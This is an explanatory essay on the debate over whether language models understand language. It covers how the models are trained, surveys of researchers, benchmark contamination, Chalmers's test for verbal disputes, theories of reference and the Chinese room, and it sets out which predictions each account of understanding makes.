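# How to test whether language models understand, and which disagreements are only about words

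## The dispute and the systems it concerns

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Researchers disagree about whether these models understand language, or the things that language describes, often while looking at the same transcripts and test scores. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "understand", and partly because they have different expectations about what the models will do or what goes on inside them. To separate these two causes, a reader needs to know how developers build the models, what each side claims, and how a test can mislead.

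### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, so that the output comes closer to a target. For a language model the target is the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. (One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".) From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could follow:

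P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A well-trained network gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The example comes from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field for philosophers. Training compares each prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, and repeats this across text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The network writes by picking a probable next token, appending it to the input and repeating the process.

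Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture. Its attention mechanism lets the internal representation of each token draw on other tokens in the passage. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the network can connect "it" with "class".

Developers call this first stage pretraining and its product a base model. A base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If someone types in a question, it may produce more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. So developers train it further on examples of prompts with good responses. Next, people rate or rank the model's outputs, and another round of training makes it produce the preferred kind more often. A further stage, added later, produces reasoning models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that these models write out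 intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their performance on tasks that involve logic.

Critics often say that a language model "only predicts the next word", and conclude that it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that the critics overlook the later stages of training, which reward things other than matching the next word of an existing text, and confuse the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system now does. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, whose simple criteria of survival and reproduction still produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

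To predict what follows "4,817 plus 2,956 equals", a network might have stored the answer, might apply a rough rule that gets the first digit right, or might carry out the addition. Training favours any method that works, so researchers have to examine the network to find out which one it uses. Keller and Eisenmann report that when Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an intermediate step for Texas before the step to Austin. The model still produced its answer one token at a time, so "it predicts the next word" remained true of it but left out the intermediate step.

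This removes one argument that language models cannot understand, but it is not evidence that they do. Other arguments from the way a model is built still stand, and Millière and Buckner accept some of them. They agree that complexity theory can prove limits on what a transformer computes, and that it is reasonable to ask whether a system that learns from text alone can represent the world the text describes. The redescription fallacy does not apply to this last question, which is about the training data rather than the training goal.

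The systems have also changed a great deal since ChatGPT first appeared in 2022. In 2025, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. As of late 2026, the strongest models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Many models now work as agents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback.

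### Two camps

Until shortly before 2022, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how large language models ended that agreement and sorts the resulting opinions into two camps.

One camp holds that the models understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote, based on conversations with Google's dialogue model LaMDA, that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Others in this camp argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that a network can learn much of that role from text. The camp cites as evidence the quality of the models' writing and their results on benchmarks, which are standard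 sets of test questions. The best models of the time often equalled or beat people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two well-known benchmarks for language understanding.

The other camp replies that a language model has no experience of the world and no mental model of it, and that it has learned the form of language from text without the meaning. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained only on language would always fall well short of human intelligence, even if its training went on "until the heat death of the universe". A common example is the word "tickle". On this view, understanding the word means connecting it with a sensation, and a language model can connect it only with more words. Another scholar compares the models to libraries, which hold a great deal of human knowledge but aren't the kind of thing that understands any of it. This camp attributes users' strong impression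 of a mind to the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a machine with understanding when its language seems even slightly humanlike. The effect is named after a very simple chatbot of the 1960s that people responded to in this way.

Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the models of 2022 lacked the concepts on which human understanding rests, which are compressed causal models that let a person predict, explain and imagine alternatives. But they asked whether larger models might come to build such concepts, and whether enormous systems of statistical correlations might produce the same abilities without them, perhaps as a nonhuman form of understanding. They also asked whether attributing understanding to a language model is a category error, a mistake about what sort of thing the model is. Experiments can provide evidence about whether a model builds causal concepts, but it is much less clear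 that any experiment could provide evidence about whether the attribution is a category error.

Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, an essay from the same year, divides people by what they would accept as evidence. Some take it as an axiom that language models lack a necessary ingredient and so cannot understand, whatever they do. Others apply a duck test and hold that a system which behaves as if it understands probably does. If a model passes a comprehension test, the axiomatic sceptic has to conclude that the test was bad, even if psychologists use it on people. The duck tester has to say how many tests are enough and what score counts as a pass, and any answer will look somewhat arbitrary. Trott ends up closer to the duck test, arguing that a scientific claim should be open to refutation, but wants researchers to use theories of understanding to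 decide which tests are worth running. Trott also notes that a strict criterion need not lead to rejection by axiom. For example, one can require an internal model of the situation that a text describes, and then check whether a language model has one.

### Surveys and public debate

The best-known survey of opinions is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022). NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds and studies language software. In May and June 2022, they asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. These percentages are based on the 327 respondents who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all such authors. Mitchell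 and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, which includes everyone who completed the survey.

The question is about what some model could do in principle, so a respondent could agree and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. The even split therefore combines disagreement about what the word means with disagreement about what the machines can do.

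On related questions, agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or sensors, so a fair number of respondents objected to the restriction to text, not to the idea that a machine could understand. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, which suggests that some people believe a model can learn to understand from text even though such tests can't measure whether it has. Those who thought that text-only models could understand also tended to see recent progress as a step toward artificial general intelligence (a rank correlation of 0.42) and to reject the idea that some important problems will need explicit representations of linguistic structure (−0.38). These correlations are moderate, but a disagreement about the word "understand" would not produce them by itself, because they involve expectations about what systems will be able to do.

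In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places read the same papers, so background assumptions probably explain part of the gap. The gap also makes the overall figure of 51% seem less reliable, because Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the membership of the field's professional association.

A later survey found more doubt about intelligence and apparently less about language. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected answers from 303 researchers in several disciplines between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% called current systems intelligent. Chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas by the number of respondents who called them intelligent. Yet only 36% ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack,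 against 59% for reasoning and 54% for generalization. Højer and colleagues see a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is shaky because the 2022 question was about what a model could ever do, while the later one was about what current systems lack. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have the ability, since 47% did not tick embodiment even though chatbots have no bodies.

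Public debate has not settled the question either. On 25 March 2025 the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in them. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that the models learn only the form of words and that a chatbot's output makes sense because its readers make sense of it. She said that claiming the models understand is extraordinary, and that the evidence would have to include open access to the training data. Bubeck answered that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and comes in degrees. In his view benchmarks do not show understanding, and one has to question a system at length to see how deep it can go. The two speakers agreed that high scores would not decide the matter,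 and in the museum's account neither named a result that would change their mind.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported the commentary in February 2026 in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues still presents a sceptical case about language understanding, followed by the replies to it.

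### Performance, competence and contamination

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, which is the ability the test's designers want to detect. The two can differ widely, as an example in Mitchell and Krakauer shows. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as humans on a test of argument comprehension. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then asked whether the statement that grand theft auto is a felony, or the statement that it is not, fits the argument. A research group later found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct answer. When the group changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

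Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It has been a recurring problem in work with false-belief stories, which psychologists use to test whether children can keep track of what other people think. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child says where the character will look for it. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave the model GPT-4 stories of this kind from earlier publications, and it did as well as people. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, the training data probably included those publications. Zhuang Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote new test items from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. Memorized text may explain the difference between the two results, though new items can also differ in difficulty. A score on a contaminated test cannot show whether a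 model has the ability or lacks it.

A low score can also mislead. The psychologist Tomer Ullman took a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still attributed a false belief to the character after many changes of this sort. Pi and colleagues (2025) later found that many such errors disappeared once the story stated what the change implied, for instance that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Those errors are better evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of bags than of an inability to represent beliefs.

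### Where the two sides expect different things

The claim that BERT relied on cue words could have been proved wrong, because it implied that the score would fall once the cues were removed. The claim about the tickle, as it stands, makes no such prediction. Someone who thinks the word is empty for a system without a body can still accept that the system will explain every joke about tickling. Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that, at the scale of today's models, any test contains correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. No result could count against that suggestion unless somebody specifies the correlations and what should happen without them. Bubeck's "eye of the beholder" remark is no easier to refute.

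Some of these disputes may disappear once the parties say what they mean. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who claims or denies it to specify the relation, the system and the target. As Keller and Eisenmann summarize this framework, the same machine can have understanding on an account based on abilities and lack it on an account based on internal models. Two researchers who hold these accounts might agree about everything the machine does and everything inside it, while researchers in other disputes would predict different results from the next experiment. Which disagreements about language models involve different predictions?

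## Telling disagreements about words from disagreements about facts

In 1907 the philosopher William James described a quarrel about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him with the trunk between them. He goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if the phrase means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone in the quarrel agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

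David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) opens with this example and offers a general method for detecting such disputes. Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word in the sentence means. The same sentence can therefore be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a factual dispute between others. People who know how the animal moved may disagree only about what "going round the squirrel" means, but people who can't agree whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse have a factual dispute. Similarly, two researchers may disagree about "this language model understands English" only because they mean different things by "understands", while another two disagree about what the model will do next.

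### Banning the disputed word

One could try to settle a suspect dispute by defining the key word, but people often can't define the words they use perfectly well. Chalmers's method of elimination gets around this:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree. This disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not itself be verbal.
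3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was about more than words, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, apart from one kind of exception.

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about a word is to see whether people can still state it without that word. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about who held the knife. But if people accept the same astronomy and disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they will struggle to say what they disagree about without the word "planet".

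The second step requires a way to tell whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. Chalmers suggests that it is if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead the parties, as reasonable people, to agree that the original sentence is true, and agreeing that the new one is false would lead them to agree that the original is false.

When the parties to a dispute offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit, which uses a separate term for each definition. In the debate about free will, freedom₁ could be the ability to do what one wants and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If the parties then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, that is their real disagreement. If they agree about everything that concerns freedom₁ and freedom₂, they disagreed only about the word. One of them may object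 that they still don't know which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that this is a question about how a community uses a word, which linguists can investigate, and that nothing else depends on the answer.

The exception in the third step arises when people have no other words for what they disagree about. Suppose two people agree about everything that a mouse's brain and body do, but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If they stop using "conscious", they will argue over whether it "has experiences" or whether "there is something it is like" to be a mouse, which is the same idea. If they give up those phrases too, they can no longer state their disagreement, but that doesn't show they never had one. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a real dispute over a concept so basic that no simpler terms can clarify it. Other candidates for such concepts are the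 moral "ought" and "exist". The list has to be short, because otherwise anyone whose dispute turned out to be about words could claim it was a bedrock dispute. Two people who agree about every other fact about a vehicle but still argue over whether it is a car are arguing about the word.

Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb and acknowledges its limits. People can use it only if they can already recognise clear cases of verbal and non-verbal disagreement. Many disputes are partly verbal, so finding a factual component doesn't show that the rest is factual. Chalmers also has no reliable test for bedrock. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for instance, thinks that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty, so he would consider the argument about the mouse verbal.

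### A worked example: does the model understand chess?

Suppose that Ana says a certain language model understands chess and Ben says it doesn't. They have watched the same games, and both accept the following:

- The model's training text included thousands of transcripts of chess games.
- In common openings it nearly always plays legal and sensible moves.
- Late in long games it has sometimes tried an illegal move.
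- When someone asks what a pin is, it gives a correct textbook answer.
- It has never seen or touched a board.

Neither can win the argument by repeating items from this list. Millière and Buckner remark that plausible moves are not very surprising from a system whose training data contained so many games, and Ana can grant that without changing her mind. So Ana and her opponent ban the words "understand", "grasp", "comprehend" and "really know", and try to say what they still disagree about.

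Ana might expect the model to play just as well from positions unlike any in recorded games, such as those produced by random legal moves, while Ben might expect it to make illegal moves there. They can test this by setting up a few hundred such positions and counting the illegal moves. They might also disagree about how the model chooses its moves. Ana might think it keeps track of where each piece stands and uses this to choose, while Ben might think it matches the latest moves to similar sequences in its training data. This is harder to check, but it is still a disagreement about how the model works.

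Before they run any tests, Ana and Ben should find out whether their dispute depends on these disagreements. If Ben wouldn't concede even if the model played well from the random positions, his objection doesn't depend on his forecast. The same is true of Ana's view if she would be just as confident after the model played badly from them. Much of the irritation in public arguments about AI comes from skipping this step, because people whose forecasts fail can then move on to a new objection without feeling inconsistent.

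If Ben didn't concede, he might answer that someone who understands chess can explain why a move is good, and that this model's explanations don't fit the moves it chooses. That is another factual claim, but it is doubtful that understanding chess always requires being able to explain moves. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *Why We Care About Understanding* that a grandmaster's sense of a position can rest on a detailed mental model that the grandmaster can't put into words.

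Ben might say instead that nobody understands chess who has never felt the threat of a mating attack. Then he and Ana are arguing about experience, and their disagreement may not rest on a more basic one. Or he might say that he wouldn't let the model coach beginners. Ana could disagree even if they accept the same error rate, because she thinks a bad lesson does less harm than he thinks it does.

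Or Ben might find he has nothing to add, because the dispute was only about words. By "understands chess," he meant that a player could teach the game and she meant that a player could play it well, and they agree that the model plays well and teaches badly.

We can use subscripts here too, with understanding₁ for reliable success in varied and new positions (the competence account) and understanding₂ for having and using an internal representation of the board (the internal-model account). Ana and Ben can then stop arguing about which one deserves the name and still disagree about whether any system could have the first without the second. Their argument over the word had hidden this substantial question about how machines can succeed.

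### Factual and verbal disputes about language models

Ben's possible answers cover the four kinds of dispute that also occur among researchers: factual, verbal, bedrock and practical.

A dispute is factual if each side can state its view without the word "understand" and expects something the other side doesn't. The question of whether BERT relied on words such as "not" was factual. So is the question of whether a model passes false-belief tests because it has read the stories before, and so are most disagreements about whether models will cope with unfamiliar problems.

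A dispute is purely verbal when both sides agree on what a model does and how it does it, but one side won't apply a word such as "understand" to it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that much of the debate about meaning starts from such agreement. According to Leighton, most parties accept that the models have no minds, that they exploit statistical patterns, and that their output helps people coordinate and changes in response to correction. They disagree about what meaning requires. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice say that a speaker means something only by intending the hearer to recognise that very intention. Others require causal links to the environment or a biological function, and still others require only a role in inference and social practice.

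Leighton still declines to call the debate merely verbal and asks what each extra requirement is needed for. We can explain how a chatbot's answer helps someone plan a trip without mentioning Gricean intentions, but we may need them to explain what makes a speaker morally accountable. Asking this question is good advice for people who accept the same facts. Leighton probably overestimates how many do, since people in the 2022 survey who disagreed about understanding also tended to expect different things from future systems.

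### Rival theories of reference

Disputes about whether a model's words mean anything are harder to classify as disagreements about words or about facts. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in the literature, which differ over two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations between expressions, such as the one that lets us conclude "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car". Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for.

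| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? | Where the reference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | – |
| Inference only | Yes | No | – |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes | The model organises its concepts in a way that resembles how the world is organised |
| Reference through history | Yes | Yes | The training text comes from people who used the words for things |
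| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Exchanges with people |

Søgaard defends a sixth position, which combines reference through structure with reference through history, and proposes a test for each pair of adjacent positions in the table. The tests show which of these disagreements an observation could settle.

The test for the first two positions is whether the language model has acquired a world model. Søgaard uses this term broadly, for any large network of concepts with recognisable relations, so even WordNet, a database of word relations, qualifies. Few people deny that current models can infer "vehicle" from "car", and Søgaard suspects that most people who say "all syntax" hold the inference-only view under another name. But Søgaard also allows that the debate may be more than "a war of words". A model that has learned to separate nouns from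 verbs can look much like one that has learned to separate things from processes, so it is hard to say where syntax stops.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that language models obviously implement systematic relations between representations, but denies that these relations amount to the kind of meaning found in human thought. It calls them "shadows" of meaningful language use and says that the human reader supplies the link from the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to the city. A defender of inferential meaning could accept all the observations in this argument and reject only its conclusion.

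Some evidence bears on the choice between inference only and reference through structure. Programs have matched up the internal word maps of two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without any sample translations, which would be very surprising if the maps reflected nothing outside each language. Whether to call this match "reference" is a separate question. Søgaard distinguishes a weak sense of reference, in which words line up with some representation of the world, from a strong sense, in which they connect to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak one.

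The dispute over the chatbots-only view is the clearest case that observation cannot settle. Søgaard imagines a base model, A, that already converses so well that training on human feedback changes none of its weights, so the resulting chatbot, B, is identical to A. The chatbots-only view implies that B's words refer and A's do not. If copies of both spread across the web, nobody could tell which ones had reference by testing them or examining their internals. Søgaard finds this absurd and rejects the view. A defender can answer that history often matters in this way, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. The example therefore does not refute the view, but it shows that the view implies nothing about what a model can do.

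Reference through history has the same feature. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke has no experience of Peano and no true beliefs about him, since the only sentence he has read about Peano was false. He can still refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.

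Mandelkern and Linzen draw on a tradition that began with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In one of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". In another, a distant planet has a liquid just like water but with a different chemical composition, and the word "water" as used there refers to that liquid, even if nobody in either place knows any chemistry. These cases count against the popular argument that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings alone can't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings' histories connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

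They leave open whether a model belongs to the relevant linguistic community, so they don't claim to have proved that its words refer. One obstacle is that Kripke required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch argues that the models' design takes the place of this intention, because developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on.

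Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a very simple program that copies stretches of its source text can produce words that refer in this sense, because each word inherits its reference from the original. Søgaard objects that this makes reference too easy. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", although one has connected "door" with slamming and the other with Benny. Their words have the same history, so a theory based on history alone gives us no reason to say that the first model understands better. But Mandelkern and Linzen set out to explain only whether a model's *words* refer, and they expressly separate this from whether the model itself refers to anything. They can agree with Søgaard that one of the two models has learned more.

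A supporter and an opponent of inherited reference can therefore agree about every test score, every internal activation and every document in the training data. If they ban "refer", "mean" and "about", they seem to have nothing left to disagree about except whether a model counts as a member of a community, and that may be another question about words. Chalmers does not include "semantic" among the bedrock terms and would probably call the remaining disagreement verbal, but he notes that other philosophers treat a mental state's being about something as basic. Either way, the disagreement is one for the theory of meaning, and a better benchmark would not settle it.

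### Consciousness, meaning and the Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer program can't understand anything comes from the philosopher John Searle. In a 1980 paper, he imagines sitting in a locked room while people outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He uses a rulebook to look up which symbols to send back. His answers convince the people outside that he speaks Chinese, but he still doesn't understand any of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the conversation.

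The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main replies:

- **The systems reply** is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. In a variant, running the program creates a separate mind that belongs neither to the man nor to the room.
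- **The robot reply** concedes that the room lacks understanding but holds that a program with cameras and limbs could acquire it. For Searle, a camera only delivers more symbols.
- **The brain simulator reply** supposes that the program copies the activity of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers that copying the pattern of activity doesn't copy the brain's power to produce understanding.
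- **The other minds reply** points out that we judge other people by their behaviour as well. Searle says that the issue is what we attribute to people, and that how we come to know about it is a separate matter.
- **The intuition reply** is that our feeling about the room may simply be wrong.

Searle stipulates that the room gives all the right answers, so no conversation can count for or against him. The robot reply doesn't provide a test either. A system with a camera can do things that a system without one can't, but Searle would accept any result and deny that it mattered.

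The journalist Robert Wright argues in *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* (Nonzero) that language models have made Searle's Chinese room argument outdated. Searle's rulebook turns one meaningless string into another, whereas a language model places each word in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". Many models also connect words with images. If "semantics" means a mapping from words to properties and things, Searle's statement that computers have none is a factual claim, and Wright has good reason to call it false.

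This doesn't refute the Chinese room argument, however. A language model's calculations are multiplications and additions, which the man in the room could in principle do by hand. His rulebook would then contain the whole map of meanings, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Wright would have to say that the understanding is in the map or in the whole process, which is the systems reply again.

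Wright also notices that the argument has changed. Searle's 1980 paper does not mention consciousness, but in 2010 he said it had shown that a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something). On the experience account, which makes consciousness or some equally inner kind of meaning a condition of understanding, the argument leads to bedrock, as with the mouse. The two sides can agree about everything a model does and contains, and neither can restate the question in simpler terms. People who agree with Dennett will say that nothing is left to ask. This disagreement is about which concepts are basic, and no experiment on a language model bears on it directly. Someone who denies understanding *only* on these grounds has therefore given no reason to expect a model to fail at anything.

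### Is the whole dispute terminological?

With so much of the debate turning on definitions, one may suspect that all of it does. A forum post, *Whether LLMs "understand" anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, makes the case briefly. Its author thinks that people use "understand" for at least four claims: that a model's weights encode a representation of the thing in question; that they encode a general ability to reason, which can model many unrelated things; that this ability includes a distinction between the model's picture of the world and the world itself; and that it includes slow, explicit reasoning of the kind people resort to when nothing quicker works. The author considers the first obviously true and the second likely, and doubts that models have achieved the other two. (Reasoning models now do something close to the last.)

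The author admits to guessing what other people mean without checking. Even if the guesses are right, they support a weaker claim than the one in the title. The author also says that evidence could in principle settle the arguments once people have cleared up the confusion. So the word is ambiguous, and some people who seem to disagree don't, but most of the disagreements it obscures are about facts.

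Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to be careful about dropping the word "understanding" and discussing the four claims separately. They propose that people have the concept of understanding because they constantly need to decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from. People want to find robust competence, the ability to succeed across varied situations, including new ones. A track record is a poor guide to this because it takes work to assemble, covers mostly routine cases, and can be the same for a student who has memorised the answers as for one who knows why they are right. As a shortcut, people ask for the principle behind an answer, change a detail and ask what would happen, or set an unusually hard problem. When someone does well, they say that the person understands, and they expect that person to cope with untested cases.

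If this is right, saying that a model "understands" a subject implies a prediction about what it can do. A patient who hears that a model "understands medicine" will expect it to handle an odd combination of symptoms, whatever definition the speaker had in mind. Chalmers allows for such cases, because he thinks words matter when people act on the words' associations, as they do with "torture" or "murder" in court.

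Queloz and Beckmann infer the concept's history from how useful it would be, rather than from records, so the history remains a conjecture. The more serious difficulty is that the shortcut may not work for machines. Queloz and Beckmann say the signs of understanding are reliable because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to produce them consistently without a mental model of the subject. A system trained on thousands of explanations of the pin might explain pins perfectly but overlook one on the board. A poor explanation also need not mean that the system will fail. They expect systems trained only for accurate prediction to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain.

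People can agree about how a model performs and still disagree about whether to use it. Two doctors, for example, might both accept that a model gets one unusual case in fifty wrong, but differ over how bad the errors are, who will catch them, and what care the patient would otherwise get. They can have this argument without mentioning understanding. But they do need to estimate how the model will perform on untested cases, and a list of past successes helps with that only if they know something about how the model achieved them.

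## Turning each account of understanding into predictions

Ana and Ben could test part of their disagreement because each had a forecast about unfamiliar chess positions. Most views about understanding yield forecasts of this kind once someone works them out. The views in the debate about language models reduce to six accounts. The memorization and heuristics accounts describe how a model gets its answers. The internal-model, competence, grounding and experience accounts describe what understanding is, so they yield predictions about a particular language model only when combined with a claim about it, such as that it has an internal model of chess.

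### The six accounts and their defenders

According to the memorization account, a model succeeds by retrieving stored text or close copies of it. Few people defend this account in a pure form. Millière and Buckner name Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues among the critics who attribute the models' success to memorization and shallow pattern matching. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that some pessimists treat the models as little more than lookup tables with an element of chance.

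On the heuristics account, a model succeeds through many narrow rules, which work on inputs similar to its training data and fail on inputs unlike it. In arithmetic, for example, one rule might put the answer in a rough range and another might supply the last digit. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) cites Nikankin and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics".

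The internal-model account says that understanding a domain means having and using an internal representation of its structure. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a version in which understanding comes in degrees. A system that merely stores its examples has none, and a system whose compact internal model supports good predictions across a wide range of conditions has a lot. Freeborn thinks most neural networks fall in between and have a "fractured understanding", made up of fragments each reliable in one area. The account concerns neural networks in general and leaves language models for later work. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do have internal representations of the world, though they find the evidence about beliefs and desires inconclusive.

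On the competence account, understanding is nothing more than reliable success across varied and new cases. The philosopher Michael Dummett held a view of this kind about language. He wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowledge of the language as rightly as we credit a person, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block quotes this passage in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against it.

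According to the grounding account, which Bender defends, understanding language requires a connection between words and the world that text alone does not give. According to the experience account, understanding requires consciousness or an equally inner kind of meaning. Its best-known defender is Searle (1980), who introduced the Chinese room in *Minds, brains, and programs*.

One person can hold several of these views. A sceptic may believe both that understanding requires experience and that language models rely on heuristics. If this sceptic predicts that a model will fail a task, the prediction comes from the belief about heuristics, so the model's success would count against only that belief.

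### What each account expects

Suppose a model trained only on text answers familiar questions about some domain well. Supporters of the memorization and heuristics accounts can each explain this. A supporter of the internal-model account may say that the model has and uses a representation of the domain, and a supporter of the competence account may say that it is reliably competent there. Supporters of the grounding and experience accounts say that it still lacks something. The table shows the results each group should expect next, with a dash where its account predicts nothing.

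| Test | Memorization | Heuristics | Internal model | Competence | Grounding | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar parts | Fails | Succeeds near the training data only | Succeeds | Succeeds | – | – |
| Familiar task with one rule changed | Gives the old answer | Often gives the old answer | Adapts, if it represents the rule | Succeeds | – | – |
| Causal questions that no text answers | Fails | Succeeds where a common association happens to fit | Succeeds, if it represents causes | Succeeds | Fails where the answer depends on physical experience | – |
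| Explaining a concept and applying it | Explains well, applies badly in new cases | The two often disagree | Usually agree (a weak prediction) | Both succeed | Agree in text, but not when applied to real objects | – |
| Reading internal states | No record of a new situation | Partial records that fail in some contexts | A record of the situation, even in new cases | – | – | – |
| Altering internal states | No orderly effect | Some related answers change | All answers that depend on the altered fact change to fit | – | – | – |
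| Transfer to a new task | None | Only where the tasks look alike | Wherever the tasks share a structure | Succeeds within the domain | Fails if the task needs perception or action | – |

The memorization entries follow from what a store of text can do. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 14, and it still gives the old products if someone redefines "×". However, a system that only retrieves text can repeat a good explanation of a concept it misapplies, such as pins in chess.

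The heuristics entries depend on what counts as near the training data. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who grants that models produce new text but thinks they succeed only on cases similar enough to their training examples. This sceptic has to say in advance which cases are similar enough. Otherwise, the sceptic can explain any result afterwards by classing the successes as near the training data and the failures as far from it.

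The entries for reading and altering internal states depend on what it takes for a state to represent something. According to Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system's robust behaviour toward the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Reading a state tests only whether it carries information, so researchers also have to alter it to find out whether the system uses it. Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success, because someone who consistently reads a map the wrong way round will consistently get lost but is still using a map. The internal-model account can therefore predict failures too, if a single mistaken representation would explain their pattern.

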